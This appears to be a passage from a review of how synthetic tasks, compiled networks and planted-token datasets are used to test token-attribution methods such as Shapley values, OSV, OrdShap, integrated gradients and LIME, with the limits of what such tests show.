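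To check whether OSV's position scores are correct, Lu and Datta used their networks that detect repeated symbols at the start of a sequence, in neighbouring positions or anywhere. Each task had 400,000 sequences of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 200, and they kept 1% of the sequences for testing. The LSTMs had four layers and the transformers two. All were at least 98% accurate.

Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the three kinds of network on sequences that began with a repeat. On 1,000 such sequences, order-sensitive Shapley values (OSV) also gave credit to the first two positions when the rule was "at the start" or "neighbouring", but not when it was "anywhere".

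The two versions of OSV distinguished the remaining two rules. For neighbouring repeats, both highlighted the first two positions, because the pair still counts if its symbols move together. For repeats at the start, the relative version spread the position credit evenly over all eight positions, because releasing almost any symbol in that version can shift the first two away from the start.

Lu and Datta then compared each explanation with a list of 16 correct scores, eight for symbols and eight for positions. For a repeat at the start, the first two symbols and the first two positions each score 1, and the rest score 0. For ordinary Shapley values, they set every position score to zero. For the transformers, they also applied gradient methods separately to the symbol embeddings and the position vectors. The table gives average correlations with the correct scores.

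| Method | LSTM, all 16 | Transformer, all 16 | Transformer, symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, absolute | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| OSV, relative | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Plain gradient (saliency) | – | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero position baseline | – | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients, shuffled position baseline | – | 0.12 | 0.52 |

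The 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values follows almost entirely from the test's design. An explanation with perfect symbol scores and no position scores correlates at 0.65 with the correct list for each of the first two rules and at 1 for the third, which averages 0.77. The gap between 0.76 and 0.97 therefore reflects missing position scores rather than wrong symbol scores. OSV's position scores were almost correct for networks that had learned three different rules, which is a more informative result than the gap.

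The gradient methods did badly even on the symbols, and their results varied widely between runs. Lu and Datta suggest three possible reasons. First, a small change to a position vector doesn't faithfully remove information about order. Second, a fixed baseline for the position vectors doesn't represent a valid sequence, while a baseline of shuffled positions needs many samples before the scores settle. Third, integrated gradients moves continuously between position vectors, although the network has only received a few separate ones.

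The zero baseline for the symbols may also have caused a problem because it gives every position the same embedding, which the network may treat as a sequence full of repeats. If so, the output hardly changes between the baseline and the input, and by completeness the scores must sum to nearly zero. OSV replaced missing symbols with random ones, which rarely repeat.

### Tokens whose value depends on their place

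For their synthetic test of OrdShap, Hill and colleagues used a formula as the model instead of training a network. The formula adds up a value for each token, and some of these values grow with the token's position $i$. A second version passes the sum through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it between 0 and 1. They drew 200 sequences of ten tokens at random from A, B, C, D and three tokens with the opposite values of A, B and C.

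If blanks add nothing, the formula for the version without the sigmoid gives each token's exact value importance (its average over the ten places) and position importance (the slope).

| Token | Value in place $i$ | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.1i^2 + 2$ | 5.85 | 1.1 |
| B | $0.1i^2$ | 3.85 | 1.1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Hill and colleagues' experiments, the pair of OrdShap scores separated all seven tokens, with or without the sigmoid. The single score from ordinary methods could not separate them. For example, a score of about 2 could belong to C in any position or to A in first position.

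However, position still affects value importance. B has no fixed value, yet its value importance is nearly twice that of C, because the score averages over positions where B has a high value. The slope is also only a rough summary, since moving B from first to second position adds 0.3, while moving it from ninth to tenth adds 1.9.

Ordinary scores contain more information about position than this comparison suggests. In the version without the sigmoid, A's Shapley value is 2.9 in every sequence where A is in third place. Plotting the scores from all 200 sequences against position would recover the whole curve, much as Dickinson and Meyer's method averages scores by position. OrdShap has the advantage of needing only one sequence.

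In the formula, each token's value depends on its own position and not on its neighbours, so the formula does not test whether OrdShap can detect interactions like the one between "not" and "good". The duplicate task tests this better, because whether a symbol is a repeat depends on the other symbols in the sequence.

### Finding the example that settles a rule

Language models can learn a rule from examples in their input. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) designed prompts in which most examples fit two rules and one example rules out one of them. For instance, if "a a b a" gives "b" and "g g j g" gives "j", the rule could be "take the third letter" or "take the odd one out". An example in which "k i k k" gives "k" rules out "take the odd one out".

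They trained six models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on five such tasks and a simple one in which the model had to look up a letter's number in a list of examples. To test the explanations, they added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive example ranked first. With ten examples in the prompt, a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

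Removing each example in turn generally worked best, which is unsurprising because the tasks were designed to be unsolvable without the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, the length of the gradient was usually the most accurate, and integrated gradients was the least accurate on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that the points between a blank prompt and the real one may represent a different task, so gradients at those points would not explain how the model handles the real prompt.

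On the letter task, removal still ranked the decisive example first only 56% of the time for Gemma-2-2B. Without that example, the model answered 98% of questions correctly when the rule was "third letter" and 0.5% when it was "odd one out". So the model defaulted to the third letter unless an example contradicted it. When the rule was "third letter", removing the decisive example barely mattered, and a low score for it was correct. The expected explanation, with the decisive example ranked first, was therefore wrong for about half the questions.

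Default rules explain only part of the failures. Without the decisive example, the model was right 68.5% of the time under one rule and 31.5% under the other on a task about adjectives and title case. The figures were almost the same on a task about adding or multiplying letters, at 65.5% and 34.5%. But removal ranked the decisive example first only 51% of the time on the adjective task, compared with 92% on the letter task.

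Accuracy also depended on the decisive example's position. On one task, removal and gradient length were more accurate when the example came early, while on the lookup task integrated gradients were more accurate when it came late. Ye and colleagues describe this as position bias in the methods. The models may also have relied more on examples in some positions than in others, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

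Grammar can also provide expected answers for natural text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) introduces an annotated dataset of real-world text for testing explanations of subject-verb agreement. A similar difficulty arises here, because a model can choose the right verb without relying on the grammatically relevant words.

### Data with nothing to learn

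Kamp and colleagues studied position bias using random sequences and labels that follow no rule. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model with rotary encoding, to sort sequences of 20 tokens into two classes. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third put different punctuation marks in random order without repeats. Each had 8,000 sequences for training and 1,000 for testing. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance on the test sequences.

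The researchers trained each model ten times from different random starting points. They compared the resulting distributions of the top-scoring token's position with the Jensen–Shannon distance,

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Kamp and colleagues used it in three measures:

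- Bias-cons is the average distance between training runs of the same model, explained by the same method. A low value means that the pattern is consistent.
- Bias-agg combines the ten runs and measures the distance from an even distribution.
- Bias-attr is a method's average distance from the other five methods on the same model.

The table gives Bias-agg for position. A method that always chose the same position out of the 20 would have a Bias-agg of about 0.92.

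| Method | BERT: words, commas, marks | ModernBERT: words, commas, marks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39, 0.53, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.66, 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18, 0.37, 0.30 | 0.11, 0.36, 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15, 0.11, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.16, 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.17, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.11, 0.34, 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP, a Shapley approximation | 0.19, 0.26, 0.23 | 0.22, 0.26, 0.10 |

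Plain gradients had the highest position bias in five of the six settings. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, their position bias was 0.66, and they strongly favoured the first token. The other methods gave much lower values for the same networks. Some of the unevenness may still be real, because a network trained on random labels can be more sensitive to its first token.

Plain gradients also had the highest Bias-attr in five of the six settings. In all six, the method with the highest Bias-attr had the highest Bias-agg too. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that an explanation unlike all the others is more likely to be biased. Some of this agreement is automatic, because when most methods are close to even, a method far from even is also far from the others.

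ModernBERT had lower average position bias than BERT on two datasets and the same average on the third. It favoured particular tokens more than BERT did on all three datasets. Rotary encoding might explain the lower position bias, but the two models also differ in size and training data.

Two common tests of faithfulness did not detect the bias. Sufficiency measures how much the probability of the correct label falls when only the top-scoring token remains. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when that token is removed. On the punctuation marks, both stayed close to zero for every method. For plain gradients on BERT, both were 0.00 even though the position bias was 0.44. These classifiers had learned nothing useful, so removing a token or keeping only one made little difference on average. Kamp and colleagues suggest using the two scores to check the model instead, since values near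 zero are consistent with a model that learned no useful pattern.

### Reordering causal sentences

Random punctuation is very unlike ordinary text, so Kamp and colleagues also trained the two models to recognise causal statements, such as sentences with "because" or "as a result of". Each input joined three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. They used 900 groups of three for training and 100 for testing, each in all six orders. Both models learned the task almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98.

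Suppose one sentence in a group of three contains the strongest evidence. Over the six possible orders, that sentence comes first, second and third twice each. If the top-scoring word always moves with its sentence, it will appear equally often in each position. An even distribution is therefore the right standard here, even though the sentences are natural text and contain different words.

The biases were mostly small. BERT's explanations somewhat favoured the last sentence, especially for non-causal inputs, where no word clearly signals the class. ModernBERT's Bias-agg was 0.01 to 0.03 for non-causal inputs and ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP for causal inputs.

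Plain gradients no longer stood out. On causal inputs, the most biased method was integrated gradients for BERT and Partition SHAP for ModernBERT, so the ranking from random sequences did not hold for this task. The two experiments are not directly comparable, though, because one used 20 token positions and the other used three sentence positions.

An uneven distribution could again come from the model. Both models learned from all six orders, so their training favored no position, but BERT might still rely slightly more on the last sentence while answering correctly in every order. Deleting the same sentence from each of the three positions and comparing how much the output changes would help show whether it does.

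## Whether synthetic tasks can validate an explanation method

On the repeated-symbol tasks, OSV's scores correlated at 0.97 with the correct ones. This result can justify trusting OSV on a real sentiment classifier only if three things are true. The trained network must follow the rule the researchers intended. That rule must determine a single correct set of scores. And a method that works on the small network must also work on a model trained on ordinary text.

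### High accuracy and the intended rule

Lu and Datta take a test accuracy of at least 98% as proof that their networks learned the tasks. This is good evidence, but a network could reach that accuracy with a different rule. A sequence of eight symbols has 28 pairs of positions. If half of the test sequences contain one repeat, and the repeats are spread evenly over these pairs, a network that never compares the third symbol with the seventh can still be right 98.2% of the time.

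A network can also learn a different rule from the intended one. Suppose the task is to say whether a string contains an odd number of a's, and 99% of the strings contain at most one. A network that only checks for an "a" will be right at least 99% of the time. Both rules give "yes" for a string with three a's. Removing any one "a" changes the answer under the intended rule, so each deserves credit, but it doesn't change the network's answer. Occlusion would accurately give each "a" a score of zero, and the benchmark would count those scores as wrong.

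Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, give a reason to expect such substitutions. They define a function's sensitivity at a string of bits as the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. Over all seven-letter strings of a's and b's, the odd-number rule has an average sensitivity of 7, the highest possible, and "contains an a" has an average sensitivity of 0.11.

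Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs on functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits. The networks learned low-sensitivity functions perfectly, but after 100,000 training steps they did little better than chance on high-sensitivity ones, although an LSTM can in principle represent any of them. Even untrained LSTMs with random weights computed less sensitive functions than randomly chosen ones. These results suggest that when the training data fit two rules, an LSTM will usually learn the less sensitive one, though the study did not test this case.

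The repeated-symbol rules are much less sensitive than the odd-number rule. OSV also gave the expected pattern for three different rules, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the networks had learned something else. So a good result is evidence that the network learned the rule and that the method explained it correctly. If every method had failed, it would have been unclear whether the methods or the networks were at fault.

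### Networks compiled from programs

The best way to remove this doubt is to skip training. Hao did so by setting the weights of LSTMs by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates this for transformers by compiling a short program into a network's weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. The other selects positions that meet a condition and averages their values, as an attention head does.

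The toy sentiment model would be easy to write as a RASP program. Each position selects the one before it and reverses its own word's score if the previous word is "not". Because RASP programs can use positions explicitly, the programmer decides whether the compiled network depends on word order.

Compiled networks differ from trained ones, however. Most of their weights are zero, and according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they have only hard attention, in which a head gives zero weight to every token it does not select. Hard attention can put gradient methods at a disadvantage. If one token has all the attention, the gradient with respect to the attention scores, $\alpha_t(u_t - f)$, is zero for every token, since $u_t$ equals $f$ for that token and $\alpha_t$ is 0 for the rest. A gradient method then attributes nothing to whatever determined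 where the head attends, though it might attribute something to it in a trained model, where attention is softer.

Even when the program is fixed, the programmer has to choose some constants. Hao varied the step size that one LSTM uses to count letters. Three versions with step sizes within 0.001 of one another classified every string identically, but integrated gradients gave them visibly different scores for the string "accb".

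Lindner and colleagues also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them into fewer dimensions, training the compression to preserve the final output and every layer's output. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. It seemed to store each item's destination as a single number, whereas the compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible destination. So near-perfect accuracy did not guarantee that the network used the intended mechanism, even though it was trained to match every layer's output.

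In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) improved a method for training small transformers to follow known programs. They ran a network on two inputs, copied one component's activations from the second run into the first, and trained the network to change its output exactly as the program would. With an earlier version of this training, components that were supposed to play no part still affected the output. The new version penalises such effects, and the resulting weights look much like those of ordinary trained networks. But when they set activations to zero instead of copying them, some of the supposedly unused components affected the output again.

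The collection of 86 networks tests methods that look for the components behind a behaviour, not methods that score tokens. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because of the unusual training, and this may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. The way researchers build a test network may therefore affect which methods of either kind succeed on it.

### One rule, several correct answers

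A network that follows its rule perfectly may still have more than one correct explanation. The table compares three definitions of importance for the rule "any repeat in the sequence", with missing symbols replaced by blanks that match nothing. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of inputs that produces the output by itself but would not if any member were removed.

| Sequence | Shapley values | Effect of removing one symbol | Minimal sufficient subsets |
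|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 1/2 for each 1 | 1 for each 1 | both 1s |
| 1 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 1/3 for each 1 | 0 for every symbol | any two of the 1s |
| 1 1 2 2 3 4 5 6 | 1/4 for each 1 and each 2 | 0 for every symbol | both 1s, or both 2s |

The definitions agree on which symbols matter for the sequence with a single repeat. They differ for the other sequences, but every entry is accurate, because no single symbol is necessary, the repeated symbols together produce the output, and any matching pair is enough. This disagreement hardly affected Lu and Datta's test, because if the last six symbols are random, only about a tenth of the sequences that begin with a repeat contain a further match.

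Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, give the example of a model that outputs 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. One review calls a film nice and then very good, so the model outputs 0.9.

| Word | Shapley value | Effect of removing it | In the minimal sufficient subset? |
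|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.42 | 0.2 | yes |
| "nice" | 0.37 | 0 | no |
| "very" | 0.12 | 0.2 | yes |

"Nice" is either the second most important word or irrelevant, depending on the kind of explanation. It had no effect on this output, but it would have had one if "good" had been missing. Camburu and colleagues argue that the two kinds of explanation are more informative together than alone.

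Both definitions can also mislead. Another of their models rates a beer's smell by attaching each opinion word to the nearest aspect, such as taste or smell. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the smell score of −0.3 comes from "peculiar". But "tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the magnitude of the −0.13 for "peculiar", because "horrible" attaches to "smell" whenever "tastes" is missing.

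To compare methods fairly, researchers therefore have to state which definition they are using. Camburu and colleagues criticise earlier studies for comparing Shapley methods with sufficient-subset methods on synthetic data without mentioning that the two have different targets, though the data happened to suit both.

Lu and Datta's test also favours the absolute version of OSV, because the stated answers are in the form that this version returns. When the rule is "a repeat at the start", the relative version rightly spreads the position credit evenly. If it gives 0.25 to each place and 1 to each of the first two symbols, its correlation with the stated answer is only 0.71. With perfect results on the other two rules, its average would be 0.90, the figure Lu and Datta report for LSTMs, so the relative version may have made no errors.

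OrdShap would also score lower for a correct answer. When the rule is "a repeat in neighbouring places", a repeated symbol scores the same everywhere except at the two ends of the sequence, where it scores less because it has only one neighbour. The slope of its scores is therefore zero, but the stated answer gives credit to its position. Hill and colleagues' synthetic test instead favours OrdShap, because its known answers translate directly into OrdShap's averages and slopes. Such tests can still check whether a method's sampling and code correctly compute what the method is defined to measure.

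### From artificial tasks to real text

Results on artificial sentences do not always carry over to natural ones. Ding and Koehn ran their plausibility test, which checks whether the highest-scoring noun agrees with the model's prediction, on both kinds. When their LSTM predicted the number of a verb, SmoothGrad scored higher than integrated gradients on template sentences (95% vs. 89%) but lower on newspaper text (78% vs. 82%). When the QRNN predicted the gender of a pronoun, SmoothGrad ranked first on template sentences, with 79%, and last on natural documents, with 50%, about what random scores would achieve. The natural texts often contain several competing nouns, so some of the change may come from the test itself.

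A middle course is to plant an artificial rule in real text, as Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did. They used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and IMDb, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented new tokens, such as #0 and #1, and tried three rules:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second special token is also present.
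- Both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They copied some of the real texts, inserted the tokens at random places, labeled the copies by the rule and added them to the training data, which grew by 20%. For the rules with two tokens, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

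Tests confirmed that the classifiers used the planted tokens. An LSTM and a BERT model trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of new planted texts correctly, while the same kinds of model trained only on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.6 points or less on average, so the classifiers could still do a real task.

Bastings and colleagues then checked whether each method ranked the planted tokens first. For the rule that depends on order, the table shows the share of the top two places that went to planted tokens.

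| Method | LSTM: Treebank, IMDb, toxicity | BERT: Treebank, IMDb, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.83, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 0.71, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |

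The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Gradient times input had been almost perfect on the LSTMs that added and subtracted numbers, but on BERT at most half of its top-ranked tokens were correct. Success on an easy rule also didn't guarantee success on a slightly harder one. On the LSTM, gradient times input always found a single planted token, but its score on IMDb fell to 0.35 when the rule also required a second token. Even a small change to a method could matter. For BERT on the Treebank, averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length lowered the score from 1.00 to about 0.42.

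In some of the planted texts, the ordinary words already suggested the right label, which could have made the planted tokens redundant. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with labels that contradicted the words and got very similar results.

The rule depends on order, but a method can pass the test without showing this, because it only has to rank both tokens at the top. Gradient length has no sign, so a perfect ranking looks the same whichever token comes first. It would also look the same for a classifier that needed both tokens but ignored their order. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores do not reveal interactions between words. Their results come from a single training run for each model. An invented token may also be easier to detect than a common word like "not".

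Known answers are harder to construct for models that write free text. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers have not settled which output to explain. It could be one token's score, the probability of a whole answer or whether the answer is correct, and the units that receive credit could range from parts of words to whole documents. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls evaluating explanations of open-ended text ill-posed, because there is no definite record of the model's internal computation to compare them with. As a rough substitute on one dataset, the study matches the wording of each generated sentence with the facts in the prompt. A match can show which fact a sentence resembles without establishing that the model used it.

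### Networks trained on random labels

When labels are random, there is no rule to learn, so researchers need not check whether the network learned the intended one. Kamp and colleagues therefore expected unbiased explanations to favour no position. But a network with chance accuracy may still rely on position if it has fitted noise in its training data. Its accuracy shows only that whatever it relies on does not predict the labels.

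For example, a network's output could be +0.01 if the first token is a full stop and −0.01 if it is a comma. The network would be right half the time. An accurate explanation would always rank the first token highest, so Bias-agg would be the highest possible. Counting only the top token also hides how small the effect is.

Kamp and colleagues reply that methods disagree about the same network, but this reply works only if the methods are supposed to measure the same thing. Let $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, with both inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The plain gradient always ranks $x_1$ first, while gradient times input does so in two thirds of cases. Both methods are correct by their own definitions, and $x_1$ ranks first more often because it has the larger coefficient in the function.

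A similar argument counts against the methods being the only source. If they were, all ten training runs of a model should give nearly the same pattern for a given method. The average distance between runs was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, and a randomisation test showed that sampling noise could not explain the differences, so part of the pattern must depend on the individual network. The evidence therefore does not fully support Kamp and colleagues' conclusion that the bias probably comes from the methods and not from the models.

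Measuring the network directly would help settle the question. Researchers could replace the token at each position in turn with random alternatives and record how much the output varies. This is Hahn and colleagues' sensitivity, measured one position at a time. It suits two of the three random datasets particularly well, because their tokens are independent of one another. If the output varied most with the first token, the plain gradient's emphasis on that token would be at least partly accurate. If the output varied equally with every position, the emphasis would be an error of the method.

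### What a failure or a success can show

A failure on a synthetic task can refute a general claim about an explanation method. LRP assigned no relevance to letters that affected the output of Hao's hand-built LSTMs, so it does not always find the inputs that matter. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks will not be faithful on large language models either. This is plausible for many failures, but not for those caused by the small networks' unusually small gradients. The gradient's length performed badly on Bastings and colleagues' LSTMs but almost perfectly on BERT, so failing on one kind of network does not rule a method out for another.

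Researchers can also use synthetic tasks to compare methods, provided they state what the scores should measure. But success on a synthetic task does not validate a method. Integrated gradients did well on one of Hao's networks and badly on another that gave the same answer as the first for every string. Hao points out that we do not know which kind of computation a trained network performs, so we cannot tell whether the method explains that kind well. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

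Someone who wants to explain a particular classifier can get more relevant evidence by planting a rule in its training data, similar to the one they suspect it uses, then retraining it and checking whether the explanation method finds the planted rule. The retrained classifier shares the original's architecture, task and most of its training data, though it is a different model.
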